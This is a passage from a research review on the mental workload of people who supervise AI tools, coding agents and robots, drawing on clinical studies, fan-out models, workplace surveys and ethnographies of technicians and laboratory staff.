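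Two decision aids, by contrast, lowered mental load. In a 2019 study by Richardson and colleagues, 32 paediatric doctors worked through simulated cases with and without PedsGuide, an aid developed at Children's Mercy hospital. Mental demand averaged 6.3 with the aid and 11.8 without it. The scale was apparently out of 20, so these scores correspond to about 32 and 59 out of 100. In an Australian simulation by Sanderson and colleagues (2023), 44 doctors and nurses used either a computer aid or paper to manage patients who needed massive blood transfusions. Average load was 57.1 with the computer and 64.5 on paper, and they made decisions faster with the computer.

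These aids replaced effort that clinicians would otherwise have made, such as working through a paper protocol, while the sepsis alert added a decision to a job that otherwise stayed the same. Another important difference is that Kandaswamy and colleagues studied a working emergency department for six months, whereas the simulations lasted one session and presumably used cases that suited the aid. Simulations like these include few irrelevant prompts, so they cannot be used to measure how much load an aid would add on an ordinary shift. Because both simulations had the same people work with and without the aid, the direction of their results is fairly trustworthy, but the size may not be.

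### When checking costs less

The programs with the clearest benefits removed a reading or a step from someone's work, while the others left the original task in place and added something to judge.

| Program | Work it removed | Work it added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Most second readings | Marks on higher-risk examinations | 44% fewer readings |
| PRAIM | No readings | Safety-net alerts | Times for the program group only |
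| Bonn prostate program | No readings | Marks to check | Highly suspicious cases 47% slower, load unchanged |
| Sepsis alert | No examinations of patients | Alerts to judge | Load up 14 points |
| PedsGuide (simulation) | Part of working out what to do | Consulting the aid | Mental demand down by nearly half |
| Transfusion aid (simulation) | Work with a paper protocol | Consulting the aid | Load down 7 points |

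This is the net-saving condition from earlier, applied to many cases. A program that removes half the readings saves the time they would have taken, almost regardless of how good its marks are. A program that only adds suggestions saves time if it speeds up the remaining work by more than the time spent checking them, which depends mainly on how often it is wrong. In PRAIM, the program raised fewer than 9 alerts per 1,000 examinations, and radiologists accepted about half of them. The British radiologist who dismissed about nine flags in ten had much more checking to do for each useful one.

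Better programs would reduce false flags, and several of these studies used software from 2021 to 2023. However, greater accuracy does not remove the duty to read everything. Even a perfect normal tag would have saved PRAIM's radiologists only the difference between a careful look and a quick one, as long as they had to look at every image. Skipping the reading altogether saves much more, but then nobody can catch the cancers that the program misses.

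There is very little evidence about mental load itself. Of the 21 studies in the review by Gong and colleagues, only three concern imaging programs and three concern alerts or decision aids. Among the imaging studies, the Bonn study found no change. Another reports a reduction for trainees without giving figures, and the third had 12 trainees rate a pneumonia program in a single session, on a modified seven-point scale. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for both groups of programs as very low. In *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, only 5 of 38 studies examined workload or the number of steps in the work. Four found a reduction and one an increase, but a count of steps does not show how demanding each step is.

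PRAIM and MASAI together covered more than 567,000 women, and neither reported how demanding the radiologists found the work.

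## Does the load grow with the number of assistants supervised?

In the hospital studies, each clinician usually checked the output of one program at a time. People who use AI agents can run several at once and switch between them. If delegation replaces doing a task with monitoring it, each added agent should add to the load.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers estimated the limit long before today's AI agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on how long a robot can work before its performance drops below an acceptable level (neglect time) and how long the person then needs to put it back on course (interaction time):

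fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an AI agent runs unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, its supervisor can attend to four others while it runs, so one person can manage 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents. Each agent takes 3 of every 15 minutes, a fifth of the supervisor's time, so five take all of it.

The formula assumes that the robots are identical and that their tasks are independent of one another, two assumptions that Crandall and Cummings (2007) state for their own work on robot teams. It also assumes that the supervisor notices at once when a robot needs help, that no two robots need help at the same time, that the interaction time does not change with the number of robots, and that a person can work without a pause.

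*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) relaxed some of these assumptions by adding the time a drone (UAV) spends waiting for its supervisor. If each agent in the example waits one minute per turn, fan-out falls to 12/(3 + 1) + 1 = 4. A minute the supervisor spends remembering what the agent was doing has the same effect, although Cummings and Mitchell count it as part of the interaction time.

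In a simulation that measured the waits, 12 people each supervised four drones with one of four levels of automated help. Waiting in a queue added an average delay of 35 seconds, while problems that the person had not noticed added 264 seconds. Including the waits reduced the calculated capacity in the busier missions by 36 to 67 per cent. The smallest reduction came with the most automated version, in which the system acted by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. People whose system recommended schedule changes struggled most, because they kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones.

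Only three people used each kind of help, and everyone supervised four drones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what limits capacity than of the exact limit. It also measured time rather than mental load.

Queues form even when the supervisor notices everything, because several agents can need attention at once. The table keeps the averages of 12 and 3 minutes but lets both times vary at random, following exponential distributions, the simplest model in queueing theory.

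| Agents | Supervisor's busy time if agents take turns | Supervisor's busy time with random timing | Average wait per turn | Output compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0 minutes | 1.0 |
| 2 | 40% | 38% | 0.6 minutes | 1.9 |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | 1.4 minutes | 2.7 |
| 4 | 80% | 69% | 2.4 minutes | 3.4 |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 3.7 minutes | 4.0 |

With five agents, the supervisor is idle for a fifth of the time, yet each agent waits almost 4 minutes per turn, and the five produce as much as four would without queues. Cummings and Mitchell cite research in which performance worsened significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. In this example, adding the fifth agent takes the supervisor past 70 per cent.

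The interaction time probably doesn't stay constant either. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and telling it. Choosing a robot and regaining its context both take longer when there are more robots. They think regaining context is probably the main upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. If they are right, load grows faster than the number of assistants.

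Much of this effort is invisible, since nobody can see when a supervisor starts to think about a robot. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest working it out from the number of robots a person can manage. If a person can manage only four agents that each run for 12 minutes, each turn must take 12/(4 − 1) = 4 minutes, even if an observer sees only 3 minutes of reading and typing. Olsen and Wood later used the equation this way in *Fan-out*.

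### Running several coding agents

Software developers now do this kind of supervision daily. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight typically ran three agents. The most anyone had run in ordinary use was eight agents, although one person also gave small, separate jobs to 20.

The 14 developers usually started a second agent to fill the time waiting for the first, so what might have been a rest became more supervision. One who ran five or six agents described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". All 14 reported extra work coordinating and monitoring the agents. The signals they most often missed were errors and requests for clarification, so agents sat idle unnoticed, as the simulated drones had.

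Their tasks were not always independent. One developer found that when agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling the results took longer than doing the jobs one after another. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. The fan-out formula leaves out this planning.

Agents also compete for the supervisor's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this mathematically, assuming that a person can answer at most one question per period. One agent might ask which time zone defines a business day while another needs a decision that only the person can make. If the first could have found the answer itself, its question delays the second unnecessarily. In the model, giving an agent more work that it can do independently may also lead it to ask sooner, since it can carry on while it waits. Agents that can work longer alone may therefore interrupt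 their supervisor more.

Long and colleagues then built a tool to help with these problems. It plans which jobs can run side by side, logs each agent's work, and shows on one screen which agents need attention. Sixteen developers tried it on short sets of six programming jobs and did comparable sets with their usual tools. With the new tool, they ran an average of 3.25 agents at the busiest moment, compared with 2.31, and finished an average of 5.69 jobs, compared with 4.19. They also reported less effort in tracking agents and switching between them, even though they were running more.

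However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent. The tool made it easier to see that an agent had finished, but not to judge whether its work was right. The jobs were short, and the people who built the tool also ran the test, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary work.

### Three ways to shift the load

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised. From the drawings and observations, the researchers derived seven stages of supervision, which partly regroup Sheridan's five. The study was observational and did not measure load.

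| Stage | What the developer does | Change from Sheridan's stages |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and tests for success | The plan is also the first instruction, so it includes the initial teaching |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning and changes while it works | Much the same |
| Wait | Leaves the agent alone and does something else | New |
| Review | Checks the finished work | Formerly part of monitoring |
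| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Now only for corrections |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand | Formerly part of intervening |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that later agents will read | Replaces the supervisor's own learning |

The waiting stage lets a person supervise several agents. One developer used the wait to plan and launch the next job, while another did other work or watched YouTube. The same agent could therefore leave one person busier and another more rested. Park and colleagues had explained Sheridan's stages to the developers before the developers drew their own, which may have made the drawings more like Sheridan's.

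To see how developers cope with these demands, Park and colleagues analysed 102 Reddit threads containing 12,912 comments. In the first 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages, of which 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. Because people write about what bothers them, these counts suggest that checking finished work is a common worry, but they do not show how developers spend their time. The developers described three ways of shifting the load.

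Some put more effort into planning so that the agent needs less attention later. One reported that agents could then run "for days without interruption". Extra planning raises fan-out only if the run grows by a larger proportion than the total attention. If 2 extra minutes of planning double the 12-minute run, fan-out rises from 5 to 24/5 + 1 = 5.8. If doubling the run takes 3 extra minutes, fan-out stays at 24/6 + 1 = 5.

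Others had agents check other agents' work. One developer had a model write a plan and a second model criticize it until the two agreed. This saves the developer some reading, but two models can agree on a mistake, and the developer is still responsible for the result.

The third way is to write reusable instructions, such as files that record a project's rules and past mistakes. Nine of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed did this too. Writing the instructions once saves effort repeatedly, although someone has to keep them up to date.

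### When an agent coordinates the others

A team of agents with one agent in charge takes the second approach further. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), a single scientist directed such a team at an American X-ray facility. A lead agent passed the scientist's goals to specialist agents that operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results. The team ran three experiments over more than 50 hours.

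Luthra and colleagues kept every message and used an AI model to classify them. The scientist wrote less than 1 per cent of the tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write), but 58 to 72 per cent of the messages that mainly proposed an idea and 52 to 74 per cent of those that mainly asked a question.

These figures count messages, which makes the scientist seem to be the main source of ideas because agents often put several ideas into one long message. In the third experiment, the lead agent wrote only 42 messages that were mainly ideas but proposed 283 ideas. When ideas are counted individually, the scientist proposed 20 to 21 per cent and the lead agent 49 to 57 per cent. The scientist had more influence over which ideas the team adopted. Of the decisions made by someone other than the idea's proposer, the scientist made just over half.

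Token counts are a poor guide to mental load because they include writing but not reading or thinking. In the third experiment, the lead agent had confirmed that the instrument could move in steps as small as 0.01 millimetres. The scientist noticed on a plot that the measurements still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, and an agent then found and corrected the fault. Pointing out such a problem takes few words, but noticing it requires sustained attention.

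The lead agent sent 67 to 72 per cent of all messages, so it did much of the coordinating that Long's developers had to do themselves. Adding a specialist agent therefore need not add another conversation for the supervisor, and the load may depend more on the number of decisions that reach the supervisor than on the number of agents. However, Luthra and colleagues did not measure load, and they studied one scientist at one facility. Human readers also agreed only moderately with the AI model about a message's main purpose, although they agreed no better with each other.

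### A limit that changes during the day

How many assistants a person can supervise also depends on what else the person has to do. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a sailor on a submarine who watches a cybersecurity display on top of several other duties. An AI system flags possible problems and explains its reasoning, but the warnings and explanations arrive faster than anyone can read them. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which security teams on land received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67 per cent of them.

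Systems that decide which alerts to show usually base the decision on how risky or uncertain each one is. Conklin and colleagues propose also basing it on how much attention the sailor has to spare. The system would estimate this from the surroundings, such as the amount of nearby traffic, without attaching sensors to anyone. In busy periods, the AI would handle more of the routine alerts and show the sailor only the most serious.

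This could make the sailor careless, because people who see few alerts may start to approve them without thinking. The proposal therefore keeps every hidden alert for later audit and requires the sailor to review a sample regularly. Conklin and colleagues have not tested the design, and they call its central claim, that the surroundings predict how well people review alerts, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

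This applies to fan-out in general. If each agent needs 6 minutes of attention instead of 3 during a busy hour, fan-out falls from 5 to 3. A supervisor who started the day with five agents then has two more than they can handle, possibly when mistakes matter most.

### The "brain fry" survey

The most widely reported evidence on this question comes from a survey by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026, under the title *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*.

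Researchers use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's mental capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of the AI users said they had experienced it at some point. That includes anyone who had a single bad afternoon as well as people who are constantly exhausted, so the figure does not show how many are struggling at any one time. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether AI had caused their fatigue.

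*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people whose work with AI required a lot of oversight expended 14 per cent more mental effort, and had 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. These differences fit the view that delegation replaces doing work with monitoring it, but they are modest, and people in demanding jobs may simply have more to oversee.

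ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that perceived productivity in the survey rose considerably with a second tool and slightly further with a third, then fell with a fourth. This resembles a fan-out limit, but the number of tools is not the number of assistants being supervised. Someone may use four tools one after another, or run ten agents in a single tool. The workers also rated their own productivity, and their output was not measured.

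Using AI to replace routine tasks was associated with lower burnout but not lower mental fatigue, according to the CHRO Association's *Patterns in AI Use*. Losing a tedious task may make a job more pleasant even if the remaining work demands just as much attention.

Press accounts give different figures for errors. Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing Brain Fry Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with brain fry made 11 per cent more minor errors and 39 per cent more major ones. ITPro gives 39 per cent for both errors and the wish to quit. Rogelberg reports that 34 per cent of people with brain fry intended to quit, compared with 25 per cent of the others. That is a relative difference of 36 per cent, but because the shares are rounded, it could be as high as 41 per cent. The 39 per cent figures for major errors and for the wish to quit may therefore both be right and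 match by coincidence. The workers reported their own errors, and people who feel exhausted may remember more of them.

The survey took place once, so it cannot show what caused what. Heavy oversight may tire people, but people with too much work may also turn to more AI tools. BCG's summary, also titled *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, says with suitable caution that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. BCG sells companies advice on adopting AI, so it benefits from the conclusion that managers need to redesign work.

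Some of the results support the view that the workplace determines the outcome. Workers reported less brain fry when managers provided training and support. According to the CHRO Association, unexplained pressure to use AI was associated with more mental fatigue. These are also correlations, and well-run departments may differ from others in many other ways.

### Will the strain pass?

The strain described in these findings may ease as people learn to supervise agents and the agents improve. Some evidence supports this. In the X-ray experiments, setting up the team of agents took 52 minutes in the first session, 35 in the second and 16 in the third. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that among 22 people developing an AI system, the median number of agent actions per human instruction rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks. However, neither study measured load. Supervisors may need to give fewer instructions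 if agents do more with each one, but longer chains of actions may also take longer to check.

Experience does not remove the strain. Ten of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had run several agents at once more than 30 times, yet all 14 found coordinating and monitoring them demanding. Axios reports that the BCG researchers found the greatest risk among people who used several tools or oversaw several agents, who were often early adopters. These findings are only weak evidence against adaptation, because experienced people also tend to run more agents. They may find five agents easier than a beginner would, but be tired because they run eight.

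Improvement may also have a limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a model in which better agents make people faster, but the time people spend specifying work, checking it and correcting errors still grows in proportion to the size of the task. The result is theoretical but consistent with the experience of Long's developers, whose new tool helped them keep track of agents more than it helped them judge the agents' work.

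People may also use any time they save to take on more work. Suppose practice cuts the attention each agent needs from 3 minutes to 2. Five agents then take up 71 per cent of the supervisor's time instead of all of it. But fan-out rises to 12/2 + 1 = 7, and a supervisor who adds two agents is as busy as before, with seven lines of work to remember instead of five. In Long's experiment, developers with the better tool ran about one more agent at the busiest moment. An eight-month ethnography at a technology company also found that AI intensified work, as described below.

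Whether the strain passes therefore depends partly on who decides how many agents a person runs. Julie Bedard of BCG told CBS News, in *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*, that AI extends "our workload and our sphere of accountability". An employer who expects more output from each improvement in the tools will keep supervisors near their limit, however skilled they become. Separating this effect from adaptation would require following the same supervisors for months and recording both their mental load and the number of agents they run, which none of these studies did.

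## What technicians do after the automation arrives

The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had to divide jobs so that their agents would not get in each other's way, and reconcile the results when they did. Researchers have recorded unplanned work of this kind since the 1980s among technicians, the people who run and repair machines. Most used ethnography or interviews, so their studies show what people did and what they thought of it, but seldom how much mental load it caused. The studies are better evidence on whether the planned division of labour holds, because several researchers stayed for years and could compare the plan with the work.

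Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, concluded from early studies that people's work usually differs fundamentally from how manuals, training programmes and organizational charts describe it. A colleague of Brown's at Xerox's research centre in California had found an example inside the company.

### Photocopier repair at Xerox

The colleague was Julian Orr, an anthropologist who was studying Xerox's service technicians by 1984 and published the results in 1996 as *Talking about Machines*. Orr had military technical training and took the technicians' three-week course on a new copier before he joined them in the field. Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* describes the study and the company's plans at length.

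Xerox had relied on military-trained technicians. After the Vietnam War ended in 1975 there were fewer of them, and the company planned to hire less skilled people and give them simpler instructions. Its old manuals had explained how the machines worked. The new ones contained decision trees, in which the technician ran a test and, depending on the result, turned to another page or replaced a part. Managers soon gave up the hiring plan but kept the decision trees. The newer copiers also ran their own diagnostics and displayed error codes. In theory, the engineers and the machine did the diagnosis, and the technician carried out the steps.

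Orr found that individual copiers had their own peculiarities, and that customers used one model for six or seven times as many copies a month as its designers had intended, which caused faults that the manual's writers had not foreseen. Technicians used the decision trees, but they tried to work out what each test was for. They diagnosed faults, often with a colleague, by piecing together an explanation that fit all the facts they had. Over breakfast or cards, they told each other "war stories", as Orr called them, about how they had solved the strangest cases.

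In one story, a machine kept shutting down and showing the code E053. Xerox had recently fitted a better circuit board, which no longer burned out when a certain part short-circuited but produced E053 instead. The instructions for that code listed several parts to replace but not the faulty one. Now and then the machine also showed a second code, F066, which looked like a mistake but led to the right part. Two technicians spent four hours finding this out, but anyone who had heard the story could check that part first.

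About half the problems came from customers misusing the copier, for example by loading paper with the curl the wrong way up. Technicians therefore taught customers how to load paper, which noises to listen for and how to describe a fault over the telephone. One technician went through the waste bin before touching the copier, because the spoiled copies showed the actual fault. According to *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (2008), a review of the book, Orr saw repair as only part of the job, which was to look after the relationship between technician, customer and machine.

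Sociologists use the term articulation work for the unplanned work of fitting tasks, people and machines together so that the planned work can happen. Here the planned work was to replace a faulty part. The articulation work included finding out which part it was, getting a useful description from the customer, and reconciling an error code with the machine's actual behavior. The radiology technician described earlier also does articulation work when re-sending images that a program failed to process. Managers easily overlook this work because, when it succeeds, they see only the result, such as a working copier.

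Managers at Xerox equated good service with following the manual and discouraged departures from it, so technicians hid theirs. One told a researcher that he never wrote notes in his manual because they might suggest that his service was not standard. Then he brought out a private sheet of tips for difficult repairs. Many at headquarters read Orr's findings as proof that technicians wasted paid time chatting.

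Orr clearly sympathized with the technicians, and he did not compare people who followed the manual with people who ignored it. His colleagues believed that following it strictly would have driven customers away, since its last resort was to replace the whole machine, but that was an opinion. A later project provided better evidence that the stories were worth the time.

### A database of technicians' tips

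In 1991, the research centre showed some technicians an AI program for diagnosing copiers. They admired it but said it would not be very useful, because it covered only common faults that everybody could already fix. The researchers then built a database called Eureka, where technicians recorded their own solutions and experienced colleagues checked them.

Xerox France gave an early version of Eureka to 40 technicians and compared them with 40 similar technicians who did not have it. After two months, the Eureka group had about 10 per cent lower parts costs and about 10 per cent shorter service times. Other measures, such as repeat visits, did not differ significantly. The trial was small, and the researchers matched the groups instead of assigning people at random, but it supports Orr's claim that knowledge from outside the manual made repairs faster.

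The company then extended Eureka to all 1,300 of its French technicians. Within a year, they were together adding about one approved tip a day, and each was consulting the database more than twice a week, or roughly 370 look-ups for every new tip. The tips came from a fifth of the technicians, about 260 people, who at that rate would each have written only one or two a year. The writing was therefore a small burden compared with the benefit, but it fell on a minority of the people who benefited.

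Xerox France offered to pay for tips. The technicians who helped design the system refused because they feared payment would encourage quantity over quality, and asked for their names on the tips instead. In Canada, Xerox expected technicians to write tips and its experts to check them, with no reduction in their other work.

### Car mechanics and guided repairs

Car makers have gone further than Xerox in automating diagnosis. *Can Any Hairdresser Fix a Car?* (2019) reports on a French manufacturer's diagnostic software, which reads the fault records in a car's computers and leads the mechanic through a repair. The manufacturer hired a team of anthropologists and designers to help improve the software, and they visited 17 garages in France, Britain, Germany, Brazil and South Korea, usually for two or three days each. The title comes from a trainer's remark that, with guided diagnosis, even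 a hairdresser could find the fault.

In the garages, the observers found that experienced mechanics followed some of the guided methods and skipped others. One senior mechanic in Le Mans showed them a guided starter motor test that cut off the fuel so the engine could not start. He tried to start the car instead, which could save half an hour. He understood the car's systems well enough to know which steps were pointless, while a beginner with the same software would have followed them.

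The garage could not always charge for the time this took. For cars under warranty, the manufacturer paid only for listed tasks done by the prescribed method, up to a maximum time. Customers paid for work on older cars, and mechanics described spending days on a diagnosis and billing for a tenth of that time. When the method didn't help, the garage bore some of the cost, and the mechanics felt pressure to work faster. The visits were too short to show how often this happened, and the examples may be worse than average because the manufacturer had asked for a study of the software's faults.

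### Robots in biology laboratories

Laboratory robots take over manual work as well as decisions. In synthetic biology, which redesigns organisms to give them new abilities, researchers use robots to move large numbers of liquid samples and machine learning to analyse the results. *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour* (Ribeiro, Meckin and colleagues, 2023) studied the field through ethnography, interviews and a survey. Scientists spent time checking, standardizing and sharing data, and preparing, repairing and supervising robots, although the field's promoters had expected automation to free them from routine work.

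Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish two processes. In amplification, automation increases the time that manual or mental tasks require, whether old or new. In diversification, it changes the types of task people do. The "digitalisation paradox" is that technology meant to simplify work makes it more complex, because people end up with more tasks and more kinds of task.

An earlier ethnography by one of the four researchers, Meckin's *Changing Infrastructural Practices* (2019), shows in detail how this happens. Meckin spent two years observing synthetic biology in Britain, mainly at one research centre. Much of the work there was pipetting, which meant moving small measured amounts of liquid into plastic plates that commonly have 96 wells. Adding four liquids to every well by hand takes 384 transfers. A robot with 96 pipettes can do it in four, so automation did relieve people of a lot of manual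 work.

The robot needed conditions that a person does not. Plates from different manufacturers have wells of different shapes and depths. A researcher adjusts to these differences without thinking, but the person programming the robot had to measure each type of plate with callipers. An error of one millimetre per plate adds up to a centimetre in a stack of ten, enough for the robot to crash into the plates. Researchers also shook and tapped each rack of disposable pipette tips before loading it, because the robot stopped whenever it failed to pick one up.

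Faster design saved time for the people who designed the DNA but made more work for those who stored it. The centre's software produced new designs quickly, but the physical DNA came from outside companies weeks or months later. Each design could have three different numbers, from the centre, an online registry and the supplier. Staff matched these by hand in spreadsheets before labelling the samples for the freezer, and the people who stored the DNA did much of this matching. Some team members felt overwhelmed.

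### Why more experiments create more routine work

A robot usually removes one step of an experiment. The steps before and after it remain, and they multiply when the laboratory uses the robot to run more experiments. An example with invented figures:

| | By hand | With a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Plates per week | 2 | 12 |
| Pipetting per plate | 3 hours | None |
| Preparing, checking and recording per plate | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
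| Programming and cleaning the robot per week | None | 3 hours |
| Total per week | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Average per plate | 4 hours | 1 hour |

The robot cuts the work per plate by three quarters, but total work rises by half. Time spent on preparing, checking and similar tasks rises from 2 hours a week to 12. The robot would still save time at up to six plates a week, three times as many as the laboratory ran before. The extra routine work depends on both the robot and how many experiments people decide to run.

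In The Conversation's *AI could make more work for us instead of simplifying our lives*, Ribeiro explains that automation let scientists test more hypotheses and more small variations of each experiment. They decided to run many more experiments, which produced more data to check and share. A department that judged the robots by the number of experiments would find a large gain, even though the scientists who prepared the experiments had more routine work than before.

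The scientists who did this work were paid no more than their managers and had no more say over it. They also reported a higher workload than the people above them did. This is one of the few measurements of workload in this literature, but it only compares ranks, so the gap may have been just as large before the robots arrived. Universities and funders judge scientists largely by publications and grants, and cleaning a robot counts towards neither. Managers spend less time in the laboratory and may not know how much of this work there is.

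This division is common in science. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 12 scientists doing hands-on work, notes that graduate students, technicians and other junior staff often do much of this work, while senior scientists write grant proposals and papers. If a robot adds hands-on tasks, junior staff will probably get most of them.

### Laboratories that run the robots for others

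Some institutions have moved the robots to biofoundries, central laboratories that run automated experiments for scientists elsewhere. For *Creativity in the BioFoundry*, Tian and Sterman (2026) held interviews of about an hour each with nine people who had founded, run or used biofoundries. Their evidence is therefore what these people remembered and chose to mention.

Scientists design the experiment, and the biofoundry carries it out. Because a run is hard to adjust once it has started, scientists have to anticipate what might go wrong. They also no longer see or smell the samples. One scientist used to know that a yeast culture had spoiled when it smelled of garbage instead of beer, but now might learn of the failure only from the final result. Bainbridge's plant operators also relied on a feel for the process, and came in early to get it.

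Biofoundries record far more data about each run than a person at a bench could. One founder said that a failing pipette, for example, shows up as a sudden drop in a pressure record. He said customers could find this themselves, but they complain to their account manager and the biofoundry's staff work out the cause. Another founder said that automation shifts much of the responsibility for making the experiment work from the scientist to whoever manages the facility, and that someone has to "babysit" a million-dollar robot.

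Records cannot replace experience with the materials. One scientist knew that a plate on a metal heater might not reach the set temperature if there was a gap beneath it, even though the log would show the right setting. He thought of this because he had heated samples by hand, and future scientists who have only sent instructions to a robot might miss it.

### Cleaning robots at an airport

In *Stories from the Frontline*, Kang and Fox (2022) studied people with much less control over the machines. Their fieldwork lasted 20 months, from June 2020 to February 2022, at an American airport that was trying out four floor-cleaning robots with ultraviolet lamps. The manufacturer supplied the robots free and used the terminal to test early versions of its software. Kang and Fox shadowed managers, held two workshops with 16 cleaners in all, and accompanied two staff members for half a shift each.

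The manufacturer said the robots would fit into the cleaners' routines and reduce their workload. The night shift polished the floors while the terminal was almost empty, and the robots were meant to do more cleaning during the day, when it was full of passengers. Some passengers tried to ride the robots, and others walked so close that the machines jerked back and forth or stopped and spilled water. New signs also blocked the mapped routes. Each time, a cleaner had to leave their own round to find the robot, often after an unexpected radio call.

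Some cleaners complained that the robots added ten minutes to their routine. That is about 2 per cent of an eight-hour day if they meant ten minutes a shift, or about 8 per cent if they meant ten minutes for each of the day's four rounds. Neither figure includes the interruptions or the effort of wondering where a robot was. Cleaners wanted the airport to hire one person to look after all the robots, which they said would relieve the rest of the additional mental load of monitoring them from a distance.

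The airport had cut its cleaning staff from 79 to about ten at the start of the pandemic and had not rehired all of them. The cleaners still working there said they each had two or three extra tasks, because of their missing colleagues as well as the robots. Kang and Fox could not separate the two causes, so the figure overstates the work added by the robots alone.

Training was short too. Cleaners watched a demonstration, and only one or two shift managers received proper instruction. The best-trained manager went through the airport's 14-point maintenance checklist and circled five tasks that nobody had taught him. Cleaners who could not fix a robot properly kept it moving in other ways, such as by emptying the tank and taking off the scrubbers. The robot then went round the terminal shining its lamp without washing the floor, and any count of robots' running hours would have included this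 time.

Fox, Shorey and colleagues developed the concept of patchwork from two sites of waste work, where robots clean floors and robotic arms sort recycling. *Patchwork* defines it as human labour in the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does. At both sites, workers continually adjusted, diagnosed and repaired the machines to keep them useful.

Patchwork is narrower than articulation work. Explaining to customers how to load paper is articulation work, and an office would need it even if its copiers were perfectly reliable. Patchwork exists only relative to a claim about what a machine can do. If the manufacturer had described its robot as a machine for empty buildings, an airport that ran it at night would have needed less patchwork.

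### Assistants for factory operators

Operators of modern production lines need to share solutions to problems, as Xerox's technicians did over breakfast. Kernan Freire (2025) explains in *LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators* that one person may set up, run and maintain a whole chain of machines, while higher output targets and the organization of shifts leave less time to talk to colleagues. Kernan Freire's research group at Delft University of Technology developed digital assistants to help. An operator who had solved a problem would tell the assistant, which would store the solution and offer it to others.

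*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a two-year test of this plan at two factories. The researchers began with prototypes that they partly simulated, moved on to voice assistants connected to a live production line, and ended with chatbots based on large language models. They analysed feedback and interviews from 40 operators and managers. The study recorded opinions and did not measure mental load or compare repair times.

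Participants thought the assistants could help them solve production problems faster, particularly new ones that had no instructions yet, but that asking an experienced colleague was better. Operators worried about surveillance, understandably, since some versions combined live data from the line with systems that track what operators are doing. Operators and managers disagreed about how much operators should share what they know and how much the factory should digitize its work.

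Adding knowledge to the assistant was another burden. The operator who records a solution already knows it, so the time saved goes to someone else, perhaps on a different shift. If writing it down takes 10 minutes and saves each later reader 20, the factory gains time from the first reader onwards, but the writer still loses 10 minutes. Some employees also keep knowledge to themselves because it gives them influence. Xerox France reduced these problems by putting the writers' names on tips and letting a minority of enthusiasts write them. A factory that expects every operator to contribute, and can see who doesn't, may get more entries but less useful ones.

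The assistants' makers could automatically record what operators do, which would spare operators the writing but increase the surveillance they fear. Asking operators to write instead keeps them in control of what they share, but it takes time during a shift that already leaves too little for conversation.

### Field service technicians and the managers' plan

*How field service technicians adapt to and shape their work practices* (2025) is a three-year case study by an insider at a company that was introducing digitally supported maintenance. Technicians assimilated, adapted or resisted the managers' plan.

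Suppose a system predicts from sensor data that a pump will fail and tells a technician to replace it. A technician who assimilates the plan replaces the pump. One who adapts it inspects the pump first and replaces it only if it is worn. One who resists keeps to the old maintenance schedule and ignores the prediction. The mechanics who skipped pointless steps were adapting their software, and so were the Xerox technicians who used a decision tree as a source of clues.

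The study found that technicians generally tried to keep organizing their work by the same principles as before, often with limited awareness of the effects elsewhere. Skilled workers may therefore correct a bad plan in one place without fixing it elsewhere. The technician who inspects the pump may be right about that pump, but if nobody records the inspection, the engineers cannot learn that the prediction was wrong, and colleagues at other sites will keep receiving the same bad advice. Xerox's managers had a similar problem, largely of their own making, because technicians who had to hide their methods could not easily pass them on outside their own team.

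### Which tasks recur, and who does them

The settings have little in common, but the added tasks are similar.

| Added work | Who did it | How the employer treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the real fault when the guidance was wrong | Copier technicians, car mechanics | Xerox disapproved of departures from the manual; garages billed only part of the time |
| Preparing materials for a robot | Laboratory researchers | Part of the job, but it earned little scientific credit |
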